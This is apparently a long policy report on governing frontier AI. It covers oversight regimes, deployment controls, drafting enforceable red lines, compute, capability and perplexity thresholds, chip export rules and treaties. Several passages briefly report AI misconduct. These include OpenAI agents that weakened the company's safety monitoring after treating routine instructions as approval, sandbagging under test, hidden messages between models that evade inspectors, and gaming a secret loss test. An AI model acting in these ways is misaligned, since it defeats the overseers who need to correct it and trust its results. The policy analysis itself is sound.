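| Accountability: must somebody explain their conduct and face consequences? | Strong | Strained | Adequate | Failing |
| Corrigibility: can anyone outside correct or halt the system? | Strong | Adequate | Failing | Strained |
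| Non-domination: can affected people challenge decisions? | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Subsidiarity: does the lowest level that can do the job hold the authority? | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| Resilience: would oversight survive the failure of one part? | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Failing |

Company commitments did worst, failing on four of the six. Medical regulation did best, largely because the agency can recall a product and has decades of experience. One of its methods might also suit AI that changes after release. A manufacturer can agree on a range of permitted updates with the agency in advance, and only changes outside that range need a new review. Safety frameworks use thresholds similarly, but the company itself decides when it has crossed one.

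The UK institute scored lower than the companies on corrigibility because it cannot compel anyone to change a model, while the companies can change their own. In 2026, for example, OpenAI paused its training, which the institute could not have ordered it to do. But the question is about outside control, which does not include a company's control over its own model. Rost concedes that another reviewer might also fail the companies on this question.

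One analyst devised the framework and assigned all the grades. The companies make the most capable systems in the sample and also have the weakest institutions, and the comparison cannot show which of these explains their poor grades. Rost presents the pattern as a hypothesis for other reviewers to test. Legislators can do something about weak institutions, but if capability is the cause, even a well-funded regulator will eventually struggle.

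*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists 20 mechanisms for controlling a model when it answers a request, such as checking customers' identities, filtering outputs and cutting off a dangerous account. Ansari then assesses how useful each would be in four settings. A mechanism is a "lever" if it is central to what the authority in that setting can do, and "supporting" if it adds some protection.

| Who is in charge | Levers | Supporting | Irrelevant | Impossible |
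|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud platforms and AI marketplaces | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| One country's regulator | 7 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Several countries under an agreement | 5 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| The industry, regulating itself | 1 | 12 | 4 | 3 |

Self-regulation came last. Its one means of control is access to a model's written reasoning, which a developer can reveal without any law. Most other mechanisms play only a supporting role, because a voluntary scheme records what willing companies already do and cannot bind the others.

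Part of the result follows from Ansari's definition of self-regulation, which excludes independent certifiers, because the three impossible mechanisms need a trusted outsider to verify them. An industry body with accredited auditors would do better, and the White House accord's promise of outside auditors is a step in that direction. The count also gives every mechanism equal weight, although cutting off a dangerous model may matter far more than counting its requests. A second rater largely agreed with the first on how ready the technology was for seven of the 20 mechanisms, but did not check how useful they were in each setting.

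The strongest setting in the table belongs to cloud companies that host other developers' models. When a customer uses an Anthropic model through Google's cloud service, Google applies its own filter for child abuse images on top of Anthropic's safeguards. For certain advanced models, it also keeps a record of prompts and answers for 60 days, whatever the developer's own policy. A regulator could require such checks from a few large cloud companies, much as governments require banks to report suspicious payments. These checks would miss anyone who downloads a model's weights and runs it on their own computer, where neither the cloud company nor the regulator can see what it is doing.

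## Which limits can be written into law and measured

An inspector with full access to a model still needs a rule that defines a breach. Many proposed red lines on AI are easy to state but very hard to apply. The hardest to apply are limits on AI development meant to prevent catastrophes.

### The parts of a workable red line

A red line that a court can apply needs four parts: a defined act or property, a responsible party, a test that outsiders can repeat, and a consequence. The American limit on lead in children's products has all four. As Bommasani and colleagues describe it, no accessible part of a product for children 12 or under may contain more than 100 parts per million of lead. The manufacturer is responsible, any competent laboratory can measure the lead, and a product that fails the test cannot legally be sold.

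AI rules often lack one of these parts. An earlier AI rule in New York let companies decide whether it applied to them. Bommasani and colleagues cite it as a warning because it led to widespread "null compliance", in which companies disclose nothing and outsiders cannot tell whether they should have.

The definition is the hardest part to draft because it can be too broad or too narrow. A broad definition covers harmless conduct. Chesterman cites the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984, which, read literally, exposed people to jail for sharing a password with a spouse or visiting non-work websites on a company computer. Prosecutors could not charge everyone who did such things, so a law like this leaves officials to choose whom to charge.

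A narrow definition lets companies get around a ban. If a law banned software that "removes clothing from photographs", a developer could still sell a program that takes a picture of someone's face and generates a nude body to match.

### The European ban on nudification apps

The EU's ban on nudification apps, which took effect on 2 December 2026, shows how much drafting it takes to outlaw even a familiar harm. The ban followed worldwide anger over nude images that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok made of people without their consent. When negotiators agreed on the ban in May, Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, said the EU had "drawn a red line", according to Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026).

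The European Union's regulation defines the forbidden result, whether pictures, video or audio, but does not specify a method. Its preamble covers borderline cases. A realistic nude of a real politician standing on the moon would be forbidden, because only the depiction of the person has to be realistic, but a cartoon would not. Medical images and clothes-fitting apps that expose nothing intimate remain legal. So does changing the background of an existing intimate picture, as long as the new version is no more revealing.

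An outsider can test an app by uploading photographs of a volunteer and checking whether it produces a nude without proof of the volunteer's consent. But the regulation sets no minimum success rate for safeguards. It requires a general-purpose image generator to have safeguards that "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of a forbidden image, and people can disagree about what is sufficient. If users requested two million forbidden images a year and the filter stopped 99.9% of the requests, the service would still produce 2,000 images. The European Commission's guidelines might help, but they were a draft when the ban took effect, with a public consultation open until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

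Testing for child sexual abuse material is even harder, because a successful test produces material that is normally a crime to make. Under the preamble, testing for compliance is legitimate only where national law provides a defence for it. An independent evaluator may therefore be able to repeat a test in one member state but not in another.

A violation carries the AI Act's usual fine for a prohibited practice, which is up to 7% of turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

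Even so, the ban may miss some of the businesses that spread these images. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it. For 22 members, they found "gateway" sites, which place a link to a nudification app next to a person's biography or portrait. The owner of such a site may neither sell nor use the app. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download. They published in October, before the ban applied, so their figures don't measure its effect.

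### Drafting a ban on self-improvement

The *Global Call* campaign's examples include a ban on systems that improve themselves without human authorisation. In one sentence, a law might read:

> No developer may train or operate an AI system that improves itself without human authorisation.

| | Nudification ban | Self-improvement ban as drafted |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | Making realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, or selling a system for it or without adequate safeguards against it | Letting a system "improve itself", with no measure of improvement |
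| Responsible party | The seller, and anyone who sets out to make such images | The developer, but not a customer who sets up a system to improve itself |
| Test | Try to make the app produce a forbidden image | None; outsiders would need the developer's internal records |
| Consequence | A fine of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover | None yet, though legislators could copy the other ban's |

The word "improves" is so broad that the sentence could forbid ordinary engineering. If an AI agent rewrites code so that its own model answers 2% faster, the model has arguably improved itself. The same is arguably true of a model that keeps notes on its mistakes and consults them the next day, even though its weights have not changed.

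The word "itself" makes the ban too narrow. An AI system that designs and trains a more capable successor does not change its own weights, so a developer could claim that no system had improved itself. Yet this process, known as recursive self-improvement, is what supporters of the ban most want to prevent.

Experts have tried to be more precise. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports that participants at the Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and the rule of law held in London in December 2025, discussed banning systems that update their own weights in real time, a method called online learning. This definition is clearer, but it is both too broad and too narrow. It would ban a spam filter that learns from every message its users report, but allow a team of AI agents to train the next frontier model in a separate run overnight.

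"Authorisation" is hard to measure because approval can be a formality. If AI agents propose 10,000 changes to a training system each day and one employee must approve them all in an eight-hour shift, the employee has less than three seconds for each. Participants at the roundtable raised the same worry about military AI, where an inspector may be unable to tell a real decision from an automatic approval. Permission can also be ambiguous. The OpenAI agents that weakened the company's safety monitoring in 2026 had treated routine instructions as approval.

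A better draft might bar a frontier developer from letting an AI system start any large training run until a named employee has approved it in writing. This tighter wording would be easier to enforce, because auditors could check the approval against the computer logs. It would also be easier to avoid, because the system could split the work into many small runs, and the employee might approve a plan that no human had understood.

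A different approach is to measure how much of the research AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of AI research and development that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. A law could require a pause at, say, 50%. But the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and a company near the limit could lower its figure by putting people nominally in charge of more projects. The access Anthropic has promised outside evaluators would make such evasion easier to catch.

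### Bans on harms and bans on techniques

Nudification was easier to define partly because it is a harm, whereas online learning is a technique. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas examines this difference in *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), which Chesterman reviewed. According to Chesterman, Maas doubts that bans on AI techniques can work, because most techniques have both good and bad uses or do not correspond to any particular harm. Bans on harms have a better historical record, but only if the drafters can specify the harm. Maas thinks a ban on AI in nuclear command and control may be gaining support.

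This history is less helpful for catastrophic risks. A regulator can find a nudification app after it has hurt people, fine the seller and deter others. If an AI system escaped human control, there might be no chance to punish anyone and try again. A limit on that risk has to apply earlier, when a model has a dangerous ability but has not yet used it. Maas therefore proposes that governments focus on capabilities.

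The Athens Roundtable shows how far experts had got with specifying unacceptable risks. Its closed session on red lines brought together 76 people from 16 countries, including officials, academics and staff of frontier AI companies. They identified seven areas:

- large-scale manipulation and harm to children;
- loss of control;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
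- autonomous control of critical infrastructure;
- lethal autonomous weapons and military escalation;
- human rights and justice.

The Future Society, which helped launch the *Global Call*, says the specific red lines in its report had notable support but not full consensus. The ban on helping people make chemical or biological weapons is the closest to law, because treaties already forbid the weapons and several participants preferred applying those treaties to AI over negotiating new ones.

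Other proposals fail on one of the four parts. Participants suggested banning systems that can hide messages to one another inside ordinary-looking text, but acknowledged that such messages are almost impossible to detect, so an inspector would have no reliable test. They also proposed that AI should recommend actions in critical infrastructure but never carry them out without a human. Read literally, that would stop software from balancing a power grid, which has to be done in a fraction of a second. On manipulation, they could not agree on how much influence counts as "material", and some feared that companies would demand numerical proof until it was too late to act. Whoever interprets the word would decide much of the policy, a problem Palmer Luckey has also raised about vague military terms.

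### Training compute as a yardstick

A limit on AI development must be tied to something measurable, and lawmakers have mostly chosen training compute, the number of computing operations used to train a model. Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. The Californian and New York laws set their thresholds at 10^26, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations comes under the European duties but not the American ones. In all three places, crossing the threshold brings extra duties but does not make the training illegal.

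The main advantage of limiting compute is that an authority could stop a forbidden training run before the model exists. A developer can estimate how much compute a run will use before it begins, and the data centres that supply the computers can check the estimate.

Compute is only loosely related to danger. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train this year could be matched in two years by an equally dangerous one that takes 0.75 × 10^26, which is below the American threshold. Developers can also reduce the training compute they need by training a small model on the outputs of a large one, or by using more computing power for each answer after training. Bommasani and colleagues list these problems and conclude that compute works best as an easy first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look.

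They recommend matching a threshold to the purpose of the rule. A rule meant to spare small firms could use the number of employees, and a rule about society's dependence on a model could use the number of users. They warn against measuring frontier developers by general features such as company size, because a small company can build a very capable model, as China's DeepSeek did. The revenue thresholds in California and New York have this weakness, since a small firm with a dangerous model would escape some of the duties.

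### Measured capability as a yardstick

A test of what a model can do is a much more direct measure of danger. But it requires a model to test, so a capability limit is better at preventing a model's release than at preventing its training. The result also depends heavily on the quality of the testing.

A law could forbid the release of any model shown to help novices with a harmless task that resembles weapons work. If 9 of 100 novices succeed with the model in a trial and 4 of 100 succeed without it, the difference is 5 percentage points. With groups this small, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the model may have given no help. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the margin falls to about 2 points, and the help becomes clear. A developer that wanted to release the model would have good reason to run the smaller trial.

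Legislators could reverse that incentive by requiring the developer to prove that its model raises success by less than 10 points. The small trial leaves open an increase of up to 12 points, so the developer would fail. The large trial puts the increase at 7 points at most, so the developer would pass. The model is the same in both cases, so the size of the trial and the burden of proof matter as much as the threshold.

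Neither rule helps if a model behaves differently under test, which the Athens participants called sandbagging.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

Pachocki proposed a third measure, perplexity, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026). Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and the score depends on the probability it gave to the one that actually came next.

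If a model gives the correct two fragments of a passage probabilities of 0.8 and 0.25, their product is 0.2. Dividing 1 by 0.2 gives 5, and taking the square root, because there are two fragments, gives a perplexity of about 2.24. This means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.24 equally likely options. Lower scores are better. A model that gave both fragments a probability of 0.5 would score 2, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, which is 0.80 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

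OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own unpublished code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He wants developers to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

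Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute as a measure, because a model trained by more efficient methods scores better even if it used no more computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one measure among several. Publishing the scores puts OpenAI at some disadvantage, since its rivals can now see its progress.

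Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own curve, but gave three reasons against relying on loss as a limit. Loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining. Developers can change the measured loss by altering the training set-up or the format of the test. And a cap on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

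Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models illustrate the first problem. The last column is Anthropic's internal index of capability, on which higher is better.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A law forbidding models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable by this index. The index is Anthropic's own, but Pachocki himself says that step-by-step reasoning before an answer does not lower a model's perplexity. A limit on loss would therefore not cover one of the main ways models have become better at hard problems.

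Outsiders would also struggle to repeat the test. Each company tests its models on its own private code, so scores can't be compared between companies, although rates of improvement may be comparable. An independent evaluator could keep a text secret and test every model on it. But under a cap, a developer benefits from a worse score, and could train a model to predict that kind of text badly while keeping its other abilities.

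Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than this suggests, because both want to combine loss with other measures. Kaplan's other measures include a model's ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

| Yardstick | When the result is known | What an outsider needs | How a developer could avoid the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Records from data centres | Use more efficient methods, or train on a larger model's outputs |
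| Dangerous capability | After training | Access to the model and skilled testers | Run small or half-hearted trials |
| Perplexity | During pretraining | The pretrained model and a shared secret text | Rely on reinforcement learning, or change the test format |

A regulator could use compute to identify which training runs to watch, and capability tests to decide whether a model is fit for release. Perplexity is most useful between these two steps, as a warning that a model is improving faster than planned. None of the three measures is yet reliable enough to serve as a red line on its own.

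### Who should change a limit

Any number in a law will become outdated, perhaps very quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about two years and nine months at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

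The EU's 2026 amendment of the AI Act was fast by legislative standards but took more than seven months. According to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026), the Commission proposed the package on 19 November 2025 and the legislators signed it on 8 July 2026. A legislature working at the same speed could still be debating a limit on loss when developers crossed it.

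Some rules can adapt without an amendment. The nudification ban requires safeguards to keep up with the state of the art, so a company must improve its filters as better ones appear. The AI Act also lets the EU's regulator consider evidence other than compute, such as whether a model has 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the regulator to dangerous models below the compute threshold.

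Bommasani and colleagues argue that policymakers need a way to replace the measure as well as change its value. An expert agency is better placed than a legislature to notice when compute is no longer a good measure of danger. It can also learn from accidents, and the Athens participants wanted incident reports to help refine old red lines and identify new ones.

But an agency that can change a limit alone may end up making the policy. Suppose a law barred models with a loss below 0.72 and the agency lowered that limit to 0.68. The change would let developers into the range where Pachocki expects transformative capabilities, even though it might look like a technical correction. Voters could not dismiss the officials responsible, and companies could lobby them out of public view. Officials could also relax the limit for a tempting case, which would weaken it as a red line.

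European legislators have kept the power to decide which AI practices are banned. The Commission must keep the list of bans under review, but the 2026 regulation lets it amend only "non-essential elements" of the law, and the bans are not among them. For a development limit, legislators could define the forbidden danger and let an agency choose the tests. The agency could tighten the test threshold at once, with published reasons and a right of appeal, but the change would lapse unless the legislature confirmed it within a few months. Only the legislature could loosen the threshold. Developers would sometimes lose months to a false alarm, and that delay is easier to justify when the risk is an engineered pandemic than for most of the other risks on the Athens list.

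## Whether one country's limits can hold

A legislature can set limits only for companies within its jurisdiction. Opponents of national limits on AI say this makes the limits self-defeating, because a democracy that restrains its own developers lets a rival take the lead or drives the work abroad. Some supporters of limits share this worry. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, argues that companies and countries with stricter standards than their rivals fall behind, so limits on AI must be global.

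The objection contains three predictions, each of which threatens different limits: companies will relocate, foreign companies will overtake domestic ones, and foreign governments will build whatever a democracy bans.

### Which limits are at risk

If a country banned very large training runs, a developer could train its model in a data centre abroad. A rule about sales is harder to avoid. The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a system on the European market, so a developer that wants European customers gains little by moving from Paris to Singapore. Threats to leave are poor evidence of what companies will do. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave.

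Foreign companies can overtake domestic ones only where a limit makes domestic products worse, later or more expensive. A cap on capability could do this to every product a developer sells. If a country banned AI surveillance of its own residents, its companies would lose some government contracts, but foreign companies could not win those contracts either.

The main worry about military limits is that foreign governments may not adopt them, since an army that needs human approval to fire its weapons might lose to one that doesn't. But if a foreign state uses AI to watch its own residents, other countries have little reason to copy it.

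A limit can also fail even if the country that sets it keeps its lead. Suppose the United States bars American models from helping with biological weapons, and a foreign lab publishes the weights of a model that does help. American companies would lose few customers, but a criminal in Ohio could download the foreign model. The American rule would still remove some sources of help, but it could not fully protect people until other countries adopted it.

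| Limit | If companies relocate | If foreign companies compete freely | If a foreign government ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI mass surveillance at home | Little effect | Little lost | Little lost |
| No nudification apps | Foreign sites may still reach users | Little lost | Little lost |
| No help with biological weapons | Rules on sales still apply | Little lost | Protection fails if others release such models |
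| Human approval for AI weapons | Little effect | Some foreign sales lost | Possible military disadvantage |
| Cap on capability | Training may move abroad | Much may be lost | Much may be lost |

The competition objection is therefore weak against most of the limits on AI use that human rights groups want, and strongest against the limits on AI development meant to prevent catastrophes.

### What a slower pace would cost

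How much a country gives up by adopting a cap depends on how far ahead it is. In January 2025 a senior US official put American models 6 to 18 months ahead of China's, according to Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China* (2025). A year later the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne in October, still placed Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead and described Chinese rivals finding ways around American chip controls.

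Suppose American developers lead their foreign rivals by seven months and both progress at the same speed. If a law makes the Americans pause once for three months, their lead falls to four months and stays there. If it instead slows them permanently by a quarter, they lose three months of their lead every year and have none left after two years and four months. A single pause to fix a known problem is therefore much easier to defend against the competition objection than a permanent slowdown.

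Dario Amodei wants a slower pace but thinks that the need to keep a lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he argued that democracies cannot simply stop, because autocracies would carry on, but that if export controls held China back for a few years, democracies could spend some of the extra time building AI more carefully.

The plan is coherent but hard to follow when nobody knows the size of the lead. A six-month delay leaves a country ahead if its lead is 14 months, but not if it is four. Amodei's company also benefits when its Chinese competitors cannot buy chips, which is a reason to check his argument against other evidence.

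The arithmetic probably overstates the disadvantage of slowing down in one way, because Chinese developers learn partly from American ones, for instance by training on the outputs of their models. Slowing American developers may therefore slow Chinese ones too. But if AI greatly speeds up its own development, a country that falls a few months behind might never catch up, so the arithmetic may also understate the disadvantage.

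The objection also assumes that a country is better off building a dangerous system before its rivals do. That is plausible for a system that finds flaws in enemy computer networks. It is much less plausible for a system that its own developer can't control, because building it first would not make it any safer for that country. If two governments both believed this, they would mainly need a way to verify each other's restraint, as the cautious labs did in the earlier example.

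### Market access as leverage

A large market's rules can sometimes spread to other countries. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the Brussels effect in a 2020 book of that name. A company that needs the European market may find it cheaper to follow European rules everywhere than to run two versions of a product.

Companies have sometimes applied one jurisdiction's rules worldwide and sometimes only where they had to. In 2023 Apple gave the iPhone a USB-C port worldwide, ahead of an EU deadline for a common charger. When Europe's data protection law took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the law's main privacy rights to customers in every country. But that spring Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish terms to its American ones, which put them outside the European law. In 2024 Apple allowed rival app stores on iPhones, as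 an EU competition law required, but only in the EU.

Whether one country's rule changes products elsewhere depends largely on how much a second version costs. A company needs a separate production line to make devices with a different charging port, but it can follow an app-store rule in one region by changing a software setting. Many limits on AI use resemble the app-store rule. A developer can switch on a filter for users in Germany and leave it off for users in Brazil, so Europe's ban on nudification apps may do little for Brazilians. Requirements about how a company trains or secures a model are harder to confine to one region, because a second training run is very expensive.

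A company can also keep a product out of Europe. In July 2024, Meta withheld a new model that handled both images and text, blaming unpredictable regulation. If Europe set a strict cap on capability, companies would probably release a weaker model there and the full one everywhere else.

Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues (2024) point out in *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* that the AI Act has no legal force outside the EU's single market and takes an approach at odds with American and Chinese regulatory cultures. Market access also gives Europe no leverage over foreign armies or over labs without European customers.

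### Chips and data centres

Controls on chips can affect a developer that sells nothing in Europe or America. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the supply chain for AI chips with that for nuclear technology. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies. A government with authority over one of those companies can slow a rival that ignores its laws.

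The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the best chip Chinese buyers can get under licence is Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But a Chinese company could rent chips in another country without importing any. In January 2025, an official quoted by Axios warned that China would seek remote computing in third countries if the next administration froze the controls announced that month. Four months later, the Trump administration said it would not enforce them.

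A new US rule, in force since 19 November 2026, restricts renting. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives its purpose as preventing companies from using foreign data centres to get around the existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how it works:

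- A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- Linked data centres count as one, so a provider cannot escape by spreading its chips over several sites.
- Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.
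- Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand now need a licence too, because of the risk that buyers will divert them. Qualifying American-owned customers are exempt.

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40% of their top speed, those chips would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations that define a frontier model in California. The rule therefore covers far more than frontier training, including many data centres that only run finished models for customers.

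Earlier chip controls have helped keep American companies in the lead, according to AsiaOne. But this leverage may weaken the more a government uses it, because each new restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to buy from Chinese suppliers. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, though he thought they were probably many years behind.

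The rule also does not limit what anyone may build. Whether a customer needs a licence depends on where its parent company is, so a Chinese lab would need one and an American lab would not, regardless of their safeguards or what they do with the chips. The same rule formally removed the January 2025 controls on the weights of advanced models. The United States now guards its lead more closely, but does not require developers to use that lead to be more cautious.

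### China's draft controls

China proposed its own controls on 16 October, when two ministries published a draft list of technologies whose export they would ban or restrict. The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. It would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

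China's commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent loss of control over technologies and their improper spread, and gave AI systems that write malicious code as an example. It also said the draft was not aimed at any particular country, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). The public consultation closed on 15 November, and exporters must register certain transfers in advance until the final rules appear.

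The exemptions are wide. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The draft would therefore do little about the criminal in Ohio. But Beijing may go further. Reuters reported in July that officials had discussed restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI.

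The draft is weak evidence that China would accept a red line, because it restricts who may receive a technology but leaves Chinese developers free to build it. But it contradicts the claim that Beijing cares only about developing AI quickly, and a government that worries about dangerous AI spreading shares at least one interest with Washington.

### What rivals have agreed before

Fear of retaliation explains at least part of why no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. That makes the record weak evidence that the world can put guardrails around dangerous technology, though Fauchet takes it as a sign of this. Treaties with inspections are a better test of whether such guardrails can work.

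The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the most encouraging precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. Each country gave the other a list of its missiles and bases. Inspectors checked the lists, watched the missiles being destroyed and made up to 20 short-notice visits a year for the first three years. Once an inspection team named a site, the host had nine hours to take the team there. Each side could also keep inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants for up to 13 years.

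These terms let two governments that deeply distrusted each other disarm at the same time. The inspections ended in 2001, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme.

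An AI treaty would be harder to verify than the INF Treaty, because a trained model is a file that someone can copy onto a few drives. A large data centre, like a missile plant, is expensive and hard to hide, and it uses as much electricity as a city. Inspectors would therefore have a better chance of catching a forbidden training run than of finding a forbidden model afterwards.

### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

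During Xi Jinping's visit to the United States in September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They had earlier agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons.

After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November, Bessent announced a broader understanding that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. He said that competition between the two countries would not affect it. The understanding could matter a great deal, because this is the kind of limit that one country finds hardest to keep alone. But Bessent mentioned no inspections, and he did not define a "major" operation or say how much involvement is enough, so it might be sufficient for an officer to approve a list of targets without reading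 it.

In the same week, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that his government would not allow AI to be stifled. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation instead. Only the second position would leave much room for American law. Neither is very encouraging for supporters of a treaty, although Trump also said that AI had some bad elements and needed very careful management.

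### The Manchester Compact

Britain hopes to bring the two powers into a wider agreement. It takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes both the United States and China, in 2027. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, had been offering Britain as an honest broker since September, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported. On 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

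- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham most fears recursive self-improvement, but the guardrails do not ban it. They describe good outcomes but do not yet set definitions, tests or consequences. The UK AI Security Institute was due to publish details of new standards before the G20 leaders met in Miami in mid-December. Burnham wants an agreement at the summit in November 2027, though he conceded that governments might have to start on safeguards sooner, according to Business Quarter.

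Burnham also wants international principles to come before a British AI bill, for which the government has set no timetable. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had called in September for comprehensive legislation. The government replied in November by stressing the role of existing regulators.

One argument for Burnham's order is that most frontier developers are American, and a British law that differed from everyone else's might only delay products in Britain. But an international principle binds no company until a national law puts it into effect. Britain could require incident reports and outside testing now without losing much competitiveness, since these duties need not make a model less capable. It could also more easily ask other countries for such rules after adopting them itself. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, supports British leadership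 on guardrails but says it needs the United States and China on board.

### An agency and a treaty for chips

Belfield would reverse the order, starting with national rules for large training runs and then creating an international body to align and check them. The table compares his two proposals with an earlier one by Robert Trager and colleagues.

| Proposal | Model | What it would verify |
|---|---|---|
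| International AI Agency | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | That companies and their data centres follow agreed safety and security standards |
| International AI Organisation (Trager and colleagues) | The UN's civil aviation agency | That each country's system of regulation meets the standard |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | That advanced chips are where their owners say, and only in countries with certified regulation |

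The International AI Agency would write standards, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits of AI. Its first checks would need no access to secrets, because staff would compare what companies publish with the rules and with independent testers' findings.

Later the agency could monitor data centres remotely, for example by sending a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A free chip returns the answer in time, while a late answer suggests that the chip may be busy with an unreported training run. The agency learns only whether the chip is in use, so the company's data stay private. Inspectors could then visit to check that nobody had tampered with the chips.

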